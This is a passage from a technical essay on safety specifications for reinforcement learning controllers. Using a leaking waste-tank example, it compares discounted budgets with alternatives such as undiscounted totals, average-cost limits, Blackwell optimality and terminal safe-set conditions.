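Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm starts without knowing the smallest nonzero transition probability, so it uses successively lower estimates. At stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ. It also halves its tolerance and its permitted chance of failure at each new stage. If the true minimum is one in a million, the estimate is low enough from stage 20 on. The permitted chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm produces only optimal policies. An operator can't tell when the algorithm has reached that stage, because it depends on the unknown transition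 probabilities.

### The chance that the plant is still running

On the survival reading, γ is the probability that the system continues after each step, not a measure of impatience. As in Shapley's games, a plant that closes permanently with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever it does, is still running at step t with probability γᵗ. If the cost cₜ arises only while the plant runs, its expected value is γᵗcₜ, and the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. Other closing patterns give other weights. If the plant were licensed to run for exactly 1,000 steps, for example, each of those steps would have a weight of 1 and later steps a weight of 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses this link between closing patterns and weights to justify general discount functions.

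On this reading, γ is something to measure. A discount factor of 0.99 means an expected life of 100 steps, or about four days if the controller acts once an hour. A plant with an expected life of 30 years has a γ of about 0.999996. At that value, the leak at step 1,000 adds 996 to the sum, which puts storage far over the budget of 10.

The derivation also assumes that costs stop when the plant closes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state this assumption in *Time Consistent Discounting*, where they say the justification works for an agent that will "not care about the future after death". Wages and pump repairs end when a plant closes, but the tank remains and keeps corroding. It leaks at step 1,000 whether or not anyone is running the plant, so the expected damage is 1,000, not 0.043.

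Closure does prevent the waste that the plant would have gone on to produce. Suppose a running plant stores one new batch at every step, and each batch leaks 1,000 steps later. The batch from step k exists with probability γᵏ. If each leak does 1,000 in damage and γ = 0.99, the expected damage is 1,000/(1−γ) = 100,000, while treating every batch would cost an expected 500. The usual discounted sum also discounts the damage for the 1,000 steps before each leak, which reduces it to 4.3 and makes storage look far better than treatment. The plant's chance of survival therefore justifies discounting a harm up to the step at which the plant causes it, but not for the delay before the harm occurs.

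It also justifies this only for expected costs. A budget that applies to every run also applies to the run in which the plant stays open to the end.

### Forecasts that get worse with distance

A model's predictions for step 1,000 are usually less reliable than those for step 10. If the model goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, as in the example from the guaranteed-safe AI framework, the probability that it is still right at step 1,000 is 0.37. This is one argument for giving less than full weight to a leak that the model predicts for that step.

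The answer depends on what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose that in this case the average damage is 200, whichever policy the plant follows. Storing the waste then has an expected damage of

0.368 × 1,000 + 0.632 × 200 = 494,

and treating it, for which the model predicts no damage at all, has 0.632 × 200 = 126. The difference is 368, exactly the value of the leak at a discount factor of 0.999. So for *choosing between* policies, model error does justify a discount.

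Unreliable forecasts don't justify discounting in a budget, which limits the level of harm. Discounting at 0.999 values the damage under the two policies at 368 and 0, when the expected levels are 494 and 126, because it in effect assumes that no harm occurs whenever the model is wrong. Unreliable forecasts make a policy that looked safe seem less safe, and this effect grows with the length of the forecast. A verifier that takes the worst case over a set of possible models behaves this way, because its bound on late harm rises as the models' predictions diverge over time. The expected levels may even understate the harm from storage, since more can go wrong with a full tank than with an empty one.

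Not all predictions get worse with distance. It is hard to predict the week in which a corroding tank will leak, but easy to predict that it will eventually leak. Uncertainty about the date alone raises the expected discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a leak that is equally likely at every step from 900 to 1,100 has an expected discounted cost about 18 per cent higher than a leak certain to occur at step 1,000, because the early dates gain more weight than the late dates lose.

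### Money, lives and interest rates

Economists have argued about discounting for a century, and *Valuing the Future* (Pearce, Groom and colleagues, 2003) calls it one of the most controversial areas of economics. The paper's case for discounting is that welfare economics counts people's preferences, people prefer now to later, and so policy must reflect that preference.

This is persuasive when the same person decides and bears the consequences, as when someone puts off a visit to the dentist. But if a plant's owners delay a leak, they are postponing damage to other people, some of whom may not have been born when the waste went into the tank. Frank Ramsey, who founded the mathematical theory of saving, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

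Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made the fullest case against discounting for time itself in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They granted that the distant future is often less certain and that later generations may well be richer. But uncertainty and wealth correlate only roughly with distance in time, so Cowen and Parfit wanted to account for each separately. In one of their examples, a person learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At any constant positive discount rate, her dessert could have outweighed that death.

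Discounting makes sense for money because money earns interest. Suppose a clean-up in 50 years will cost $1 million and safe investments return 3 per cent a year after inflation. An owner who sets aside $228,000 today can pay the whole bill, so $228,000 is the right figure to record. Now suppose the leak will also kill ten people at that time. The same discount factor counts those ten deaths as 2.3, so a planner who used it would rather save three people today than those ten. But no investment can turn three lives saved today into ten saved in 50 years. The fund could pay to prevent the deaths, in which case the planner should discount the cost of prevention and count no deaths. The calculation also requires someone to set the money aside, and the plant that stores its waste sets aside nothing.

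A formula that goes back to Ramsey separates the parts of a discount rate for money:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here ρ is the *pure rate of time preference*, the discount applied to well-being merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government set ρ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, and recommended strong early action. William Nordhaus objected that this result depended on a near-zero ρ and that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. His own model set ρ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 per cent when growth is 2 per cent.

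| | ρ | Rate for money | $1 million of damage in 100 years | 1,000 deaths in 100 years, discounted by ρ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1.4% | $249,000 | 905 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 5.5% | $4,700 | 226 |

The last column leaves out growth because a death is no less bad when the victim is richer. Even Stern's figure is below 1,000, but his ρ is a survival probability, not a preference. It accounts for the chance that humanity dies out for unrelated reasons, leaving nobody to harm. That is the right survival probability to use for a harm that outlasts the plant.

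Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that disagreement over the discount rate favours low rates for the far future. If 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be right, one should average the weights they produce, not the rates. The equivalent single rate is then 3.2 per cent over ten years, 2.1 over 100 and 1.6 over 300, because the higher rate soon contributes almost nothing to the average. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the rate rise with distance. In a joint 2010 paper, he and Weitzman agreed that lasting uncertainty about rates should push the long-run rate down towards its lowest possible value. Pearce and colleagues saw declining rates as a way to escape the "tyranny of discounting", and applied them to nuclear power and global warming.

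Weitzman's averaging has a large effect on the waste example. If γ is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.9999, the leak's average weight is 0.45, and it adds 452 to the sum. Declining rates could therefore also be used in writing specifications.

For a controller that acts once an hour, the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus hardly matters. Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent a year corresponds to an hourly γ of about 0.999994, at which the leak, six weeks away, adds 994 to the discounted sum. At Stern's rate it adds 998. A γ of 0.99 per hour removes 99 per cent of a harm's weight in 19 days, a far steeper discount than any position in the economic debate supports.

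### Keeping to a plan

A constant γ also prevents an agent's preferences from reversing merely because time passes. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, yet prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. After 30 days they reverse their original choice without having learned anything new. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay from the present moment, exponential discounting is the only scheme that avoids such reversals.

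Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an inconsistent scheme can do. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer the agent waits: 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later, always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 collects at step 9 or 10, which are equally good.

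An agent that foresees its own change of mind can plan around it. In another of their examples, taking a reward at once is worth 8 and the best longer plan is worth 9. If the agent starts the longer plan, its weights will have changed by the next step, and it will switch to a course worth only 5 by its current weights, so it should take the 8.

Consistency is not an argument for γ below 1, although Strotz's result seems to make it one. Lattimore and Hutter's general theorem allows the weights to depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. A scheme is then consistent exactly when the weights used at any later time are proportional to the original ones. Any weights tied to fixed dates pass this test, including equal weights for every step up to a fixed date. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* describes another consistent scheme, in which the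 effective horizon grows as the agent gets older. The loss from small deviations is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights, so rounding errors are harmless.

Declining discount rates keep preferences consistent over time if the schedule counts from a fixed year. If a regulator restarts the schedule at every annual review, the steep early rate always applies to the coming year, and a costly repair that looked worthwhile a year ahead can look premature when the time comes. Consistency also affects training. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares learning methods for general discount functions, and the one that keeps its preferences consistent over time converged faster to high returns than one that does not.

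## How can long-run harm be specified without discounting?

The simplest alternative is to set γ to 1 and limit the undiscounted total harm. A budget of 10 then permits treating the waste but rules out storing it, no matter when the leak occurs.

### A plain total, with the remaining budget in the state

A controller that must keep its total cost within a budget has to track how much of the budget is left. Sootla and colleagues do this by including the remaining budget z in the state. At γ = 1, a step with cost c lowers z to z − c, so an unspent budget stays the same instead of growing as it does under discounting. A plant that stores its waste still has its budget of 10 when the tank leaks, and the leak's cost of 1,000 lowers it to −990.

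An undiscounted budget is also easier to track. If costs are non-negative whole numbers, a budget of 10 has only 11 possible remaining values, from 0 to 10. A finite-state machine can therefore track it exactly with 12 states, one of which is for runs that exceed the budget. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, exact tracking can require infinitely many states.

One trained policy can serve many budgets because the remaining budget is part of the state. To train such a policy, Sootla and colleagues suggest starting each episode with a randomly drawn budget. They concede that a limit on every run can be too restrictive and that their method does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), found that changing the starting budget on a schedule during training can reduce those violations.

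If a budget limits the undiscounted total of harm, ordinary recurring harm eventually uses it up. A plant with an expected spill damage of 0.1 per step uses up a budget of 10 in 100 steps. If treating each batch adds 5, two batches exhaust the budget and the plant can never accept a third. Designers therefore have to set the budget per batch or per period, and harm after the period ends no longer counts.

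A ban on leaks avoids this problem because it is a zero budget for leak damage alone, so the cost of treatment does not count towards it. Like any zero budget, it is impossible to meet if some risk is unavoidable.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which recommends γ = 1 for counting violations, applies it to a system that learns to follow norms with exceptions, such as a rule against stopping on the road that does not apply to a taxi on duty. For each action, the system estimates future reward and future violations separately, and it puts compliance first. The thesis advises against subtracting violations from the reward, because a large enough reward could then outweigh a violation. Keeping the two apart also avoids a problem that separate discount factors cause in Lagrangian training, where the penalty weight on a violation drifts over time, since a strict order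 of priority needs no such weight. In the waste plant, storage leads to one violation and treatment to none, so no amount of extra output makes storage the better choice.

The advice applies only to problems that end, either in a final state or after a fixed number of steps. If training episodes stop at step 500, the leak at step 1,000 is never counted.

### Total cost until the job is done

Georgiev and colleagues keep the sum finite without a time limit by including a *termination action*, which is available only in a goal state and ends all further costs. The total is then finite whenever the system can reach the goal, however many steps that takes. With this action, the optimal policy in their six-state example always finishes.

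For the waste plant, the best policy depends on what counts as the goal. If the plant may terminate only when it holds no untreated waste, treatment costs 5 in total and storage costs 1,000. Paying a small recurring fee to hold off the leak is no longer cheaper than treatment, because the payments add up without limit. But if the plant may also terminate with a full tank, the best policy is to store the waste and terminate at once, for a total of 0, which leaves out the leak entirely, whereas discounting only reduces its weight.

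The method also requires at least one policy under which the system is certain to finish. If every step has a cost and there is a small, unavoidable chance of a fault after which the tank can never be emptied, every policy has an infinite expected total cost, and the criterion cannot rank them.

For jobs that repeat forever, Georgiev and colleagues send the system back to the start each time it reaches the goal, give it a bonus, and minimise the average cost per step. In the six-state example, a full cycle takes six steps including the reset and costs 15 minus the bonus, while staying in state 0 costs 1 per step. Without a bonus, the cycle averages 2.5 per step, so the system stays in state 0, as it does under heavy discounting. The bonus must exceed 9 to bring the cycle's average below 1.

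A bonus can also be too large. If a reckless shortcut completed the cycle in three steps with a penalty of 20, a bonus above 25 would make the shortcut the better choice, because the agent would collect the bonus twice as often. The paper gives exact conditions under which the one-off and repeated versions of a problem have the same optimal policy.

### Long-run average cost

The *long-run average cost* of a policy is its expected total cost over N steps, divided by N, in the limit as N grows. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) give the example of a wireless sensor that must send as many packets as possible while keeping its average power use below a limit. Future power use counts as much as present use, and nobody has to choose a discount factor or an end date.

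A limit on long-run average harm per step suits harm that keeps recurring. Suppose the waste plant receives a new batch at every step. Treating every batch causes an average harm of 5 per step. Storing every batch causes an average harm of 1,000 per step, because after the first 1,000 steps one tank leaks at every step. A limit of 10 per step therefore allows treatment and rules out storage, because the initial period without leaks doesn't affect the long-run average. An average limit also rules out the policy that met a discounted budget by delaying its dangerous behavior.

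Agnihotri's main objection to discounted safety constraints, in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), is that they lead training methods to policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. His thesis presents ACPO (Average-Constrained Policy Optimization), a training method for average-cost limits developed with Rahul Jain and Haipeng Luo.

He explains that raising γ in an existing method does not work well. These methods change the policy in small steps and need a bound on how much each step can alter the long-run outcome. The standard bound for discounted sums has an error term with the factor 1/(1−γ)², which grows a hundredfold with each nine added to γ (from 0.9 to 0.99, for example), so the bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1. ACPO uses a different bound, based on how quickly the system's behaviour settles into its long-run pattern. It also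 judges actions by how far later rewards and costs depart from their long-run averages instead of by discounted sums.

Agnihotri tested ACPO against five established methods on simulated robots, with five runs per task. He gave a large discount factor to methods built for discounting and a Lagrangian penalty to methods without constraints. ACPO performed best overall. The tasks had up to 10⁹⁶ states, whereas the earlier average-cost experiments he cites had at most 128. The comparison supports ACPO as a training method but is weaker evidence about discounting itself, because ACPO differs from the other methods in several ways, including how it estimates the value of actions and how it sets the size of each update.

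### Why a single leak has an average cost of zero

The long-run average fails completely in the original waste example, which has one batch and one leak. Damage of 1,000 averaged over N steps is 1,000/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Storage and treatment therefore both have a long-run average of exactly 0, and both satisfy any limit. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average ignores anything that happens within a finite time.

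Even infinitely many leaks can average zero if they become rare enough. If tanks leak at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are 20 leaks in the first million steps, or 0.00002 per step, and this average approaches zero over time while the total damage grows without limit. A limit on the long-run average also can't be enforced by observation. Whatever a plant has done so far, its later behaviour can still bring the average to any value, so no finite record proves a violation.

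The theory of learning under average limits has a related weakness. Aggarwal and colleagues mostly assume, as Agnihotri does, that the system is *ergodic*, which they define as every state remaining reachable from every other under every policy. Every policy then keeps returning to every state, including the harmful ones, so under this assumption a policy can make harm rare but cannot avoid it entirely.

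Two papers from 2026 use a weaker assumption, that the system is *weakly communicating*. This means that, apart from some states it leaves for good under any policy, the system can get from any state to any other with suitable actions. Both papers measure a learner's total excess over its cost limit across T steps. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) lowered the best known growth rate of this excess from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) for one class of large models. It also proved that subtracting a weighted cost from the reward, as Lagrangian training does, still gives the correct optimal value. For models small enough to list every state, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gave the first efficient method to reach √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the three rates give an excess of about 32,000,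 10,000 and 1,000 over a million steps.

The √T method includes the accumulated excess in the state, as Sootla and colleagues include the remaining budget. They impose an infinite penalty on any overrun, whereas this method's penalty per unit of new excess is close to zero while the total excess is small, rises gradually with it, and then levels off at a fixed maximum. The method is efficient only in a relative sense, since the stated number of operations for ten states, two actions and a million steps is on the order of 2 × 10¹⁷.

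The waste plant does not satisfy even the weaker assumption, because it can never reach the leaked state once it has treated the batch, and it cannot return to a clean site once the tank has leaked. The new guarantees therefore apply to harm the system can recover from, such as excess power use or overlong queues, but not to irreversible harm.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use average cost only for performance and treat safety as a separate requirement. They point out that a car must keep its distance at every moment, since it can collide in a single step. One controller minimises average cost, and a second tries to keep the system inside a set of safe states by maximising the long-run rate of survival. If the chance of still being safe after n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, the second controller makes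 Λ as large as possible.

Survival rates rank policies sensibly even when some risk is unavoidable, and they involve no discount. In the waste example, Λ is 1 for treatment and 0 for storage, because no run with storage survives past step 1,000. However, the proofs assume that the system can move between all its safe states under every policy, and a tank that only gets older violates this. Without that assumption, a one-off risk can also leave the survival rate unchanged. For example, a policy with a 50 per cent chance of disaster at step 0 and no risk afterwards still has Λ = 1.

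### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Discounting itself can supply a criterion that treats the far future fairly if the discount factor γ is allowed to approach 1. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself, not including 1. The statistician David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962 and proved that every finite MDP has such a policy.

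In the waste example, storage has a discounted cost of 1,000γ¹⁰⁰⁰ and treatment a cost of 5. Treatment wins when

γ > (5/1,000)^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9947.

Treatment is also better for every larger γ, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy. (Storage also exceeds the budget of 10, but only from about γ = 0.9954.) Blackwell optimality thus separates two policies that tied under the long-run average. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the general result that a Blackwell-optimal policy always has the best possible long-run average too.

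Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why the preference between policies cannot keep switching as γ rises. For a fixed policy in a finite model, the discounted sum is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' sums is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies that choose actions from the current state alone, their order stops changing once γ passes the largest of these points.

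A high enough γ is hard to choose because it depends on when the leak occurs. For a leak worth 1,000 at step t, γ must be within about 5.3/t of 1, so a leak at step 10,000 needs γ above 0.99947 and one at step 100,000 needs γ above 0.999947. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a single γ can serve any finite collection of problems. No single γ works for every possible tank, because the leak can always come later.

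Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, give the best general bounds so far. Their model has n states, whole-number costs of at most W, and transition probabilities that are all fractions with the same denominator M. Write ρ for (1−γ)/γ, which is almost the same as 1−γ when γ is close to 1. They prove that γ is always close enough to 1 if ρ is below

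1 / (4WMⁿ⁻¹ · K),

where K is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of fixed size from n+1 items. The waste plant has 1,002 states if each age of the tank is one state. It involves no chance, so M is 1, and W is 1,000. The formula then requires 1−γ to be below about 10⁻³⁰⁴, though a gap of 0.005 is enough in reality.

Such caution is sometimes justified, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct a model in which the true threshold is nearly as extreme as the bound. In the plant version of this model, an action brings a benefit of 1 each time, but it can set off a chain of rare failures. If they all occur, the plant does 1 unit of damage at each step forever. With three failures, each with a chance of one in 1,000, one use in a billion leads to this permanent damage. An optimal policy avoids the action only if 1−γ is below about one billionth. At that value the effective horizon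 is a billion steps, and the running time of standard algorithms grows with the horizon. For models without chance, a wide gap remains between the worst known examples and the general bound.

In practice, γ must lie above the threshold but below a limit set by the software. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a program would round 1 − 10⁻³⁰⁴ to exactly 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a γ too close to 1 can fail even before it rounds to 1, because rounding hides the small differences that separate a Blackwell-optimal policy from one that is only optimal on average.

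An engineer can avoid choosing γ by comparing policies in stages. The engineer first compares their long-run averages and, if those tie, compares the totals that remain after subtracting the average at each step. Later stages handle further ties. The waste example needs only two stages, because both averages are 0 and the totals are 5 and 1,000. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an algorithm of this kind that solves up to three linear programs per stage, and in 2023 they knew of no public implementation.

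Blackwell optimality identifies the best policy but sets no limit on harm, so a verifier cannot use it to decide whether that policy is good enough.

### Turning "never" into an average

A single leak can affect a long-run average if the score at each step depends on whether a leak has already occurred. Suppose each step scores 1 until the first leak and 0 from then on. A run without leaks then averages 1, while a run with a leak averages 0, whether the leak comes at step 1,000 or at step one billion, because infinitely many steps that score 0 follow it. The expected average over all runs is exactly the probability that the plant never leaks.

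*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that for every goal in linear temporal logic, and for a somewhat larger class of goals, there is a finite-state *reward machine* such that any policy with the best average reward also has the best chance of meeting the goal. The paper also proves that memory is necessary in general. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the leak itself can change the reward at only one step, which does not affect the long-run average.

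In the waste example, treatment scores 1 and storage scores 0. This is as strict as the ordinary "never" and has the same disadvantages. A leak that does 1 unit of harm and a leak that does 1,000 both score 0. So does any plant with a constant risk of a leak at each step, however small.

The paper gives a learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy, but only in the limit. There was little room for a stronger guarantee, because Yang and colleagues had shown that no fixed number of trials is enough for a goal such as "never a leak". The translated problems also tend to contain states with no way back, because the machine's record of a leak is permanent. The fast average-cost methods of 2026 exclude such problems.

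### A deadline and a safe place to stop

Finite sums are easy to check, but they leave out any harm that occurs after the last step. A specification can account for later harm by adding a condition on the system's final state. Suppose the plant controller runs for 100 steps with an undiscounted budget of 10. Storage meets the budget with a total of 0. If the specification also requires that the plant hold no untreated waste at step 100, storage fails and treatment passes. Whoever writes the specification has to identify untreated waste as something the plant may not leave behind, but doesn't have to model the leak itself.

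In its general form, the condition requires the system to reach a set of states where it can stay without doing harm. Engineers call a set *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside. A proof that the system reaches the set in finitely many steps, doing no harm on the way, then covers all time, because the system never needs to leave.

The meaning of "can stay" depends on who is in charge afterwards. Suppose treatment works until step 300. A full tank at step 100 is still harmless in principle, because someone could treat the waste later. But if the controller shuts down at step 100, nobody will treat it. The final condition must therefore hold for whatever controller takes over, and also if none does.

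Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea continuously instead of at one deadline. They start from a small set of states in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. They then train a backup policy only to bring the system into that set quickly and without harm. A state is acceptable if the backup policy would succeed from there within a fixed time. While the system operates, a filter replaces any action that would lead to an unacceptable state with the nearest action that keeps the system in an acceptable one.

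In the waste plant example, the safe set consists of the states in which the waste has been treated, and the backup policy is to treat it. The filter would let a controller store the waste until the last step at which treatment works, then force the controller to treat it. Unlike a repeated check against a fresh discounted budget, the filter cannot act too late, because it depends on whether a remedy is still available, not on how far away the leak is.

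Too short a horizon also does less damage here than too low a discount factor, which makes the specification permit harm that it should forbid. If the backup policy gets too little time, the filter rejects some safe states and the plant loses output.

Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a lane-keeping vehicle and on a drone with a ten-dimensional state that had to fly loops. The method was safe in every case on both and outperformed every method they compared it with. The guarantee requires an exact, deterministic model of the system, which for a corroding tank means knowing when treatment stops working.

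Methods that learn the safe set from experience often bring the discount factor back. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, score each state by its *safety margin*, which is negative if the state is harmful. The safety value of a state is the worst margin on the way ahead, and a system is safe wherever this value is not negative. Because the update for the worst margin does not converge reliably, they use a discounted version:

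V = (1−γ) × current margin + γ × the smaller of the current margin and the next V.

Suppose the margin is 1 in every harmless state and −1 at the leak. By this formula, a state k steps before an unavoidable leak has the value 1 − 2γᵏ, so at γ = 0.99 the warning comes only 68 steps before the leak, as with the scores of Xue and colleagues. Even with a margin of −1,000 at the leak, the warning comes too late to flag the stored waste at step 0. Rao and colleagues therefore identify the safe set with the limit as γ approaches 1. Their simulated robots had almost no violations in tests, but such tasks involve near-term dangers.

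### Weights that fall more slowly

A designer who wants to keep some preference for the present could use weights that fall more slowly than γᵗ. For example, the weight 1/(1 + t/100) is 1/2 at step 100 and 1/11 at step 1,000. With this weight, the leak adds 91 to the sum, and storage exceeds the budget of 10. The leak would fit the budget only if it happened at step 9,900 or later, compared with step 459 or later at γ = 0.99.

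Slow weights also handle growing harm much better, because any harm that grows by a fixed percentage per step eventually grows faster than the weights shrink. If a harm of 1,000 grows by 0.5 per cent for each step of delay, its weighted value falls to about 823 at step 100 and then rises, so delaying it never brings it within the budget. At γ = 0.99, the same harm fits within the budget if it is delayed by at least 910 steps.

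These weights, however, add up to infinity, so the weighted sum of damage can no longer rank plants that do permanent damage. A plant that does 0.1 units of damage at every step exceeds the budget after about 170 steps. Squaring the weights makes their sum finite, at roughly 100, but then the leak at step 1,000 adds only 8.3. Treatment still ranks first, with a total of 5, but storage is back within the budget.

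Weights that decline more slowly but are always measured from the present also allow preference reversals, which a constant γ prevents. Suppose a leak at step 1,000 would do only 8 units of damage, and the plant can treat the waste only at step 900, at a cost of 5 units. At step 0, the weighted cost is 0.5 for treatment and 0.73 for the leak, so the plant plans to treat the waste. At step 900, treatment costs 5 and the leak, now 100 steps away, counts as 4, so the plant drops its plan and lets the tank leak.

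Counting the weights from a fixed date prevents the reversal, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies, but identical decisions then get different answers at different times. Suppose a batch can be treated for 5 on arrival or stored, in which case it leaks 1,000 steps later, again with damage of 8. At step 0, treatment has a weighted value of 5 and the leak 0.73, so the plant stores the batch. At step 9,000, the weights of the two dates are 1/91 and 1/101, which makes the values 0.055 and 0.079, so the plant treats it. A regulator would have to accept that new plants may store batches that old plants must treat.

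### The verdicts on the waste example

The table applies each proposal to the original example, with one batch at step 0 and a leak worth 1,000 at step 1,000.

| Specification | Treat | Store | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total of at most 10 | 5, passes | 1,000, fails | steady harm uses up any budget |
| Ban on leaks | passes | fails | no policy passes if some risk is unavoidable |
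| Total cost until no waste is left | 5, preferred | 1,000 | the job must be one that can end |
| Long-run average cost of at most 10 | 0, passes | 0, passes | any finite amount of harm counts as zero |
| Blackwell optimality | preferred | rejected | ranks policies but sets no limit on harm |
| "Never a leak" as an average reward | 1 | 0 | severity and timing of leaks have no effect |
| 100 steps, total of at most 10 | 5, passes | 0, passes | all harm after the deadline |
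| The same, with no untreated waste at the end | 5, passes | fails | someone must know which final states are safe |
| Weights 1/(1 + t/100), budget of 10 | 5, passes | 91, fails | finite sums, and either stable plans or equal treatment over time |
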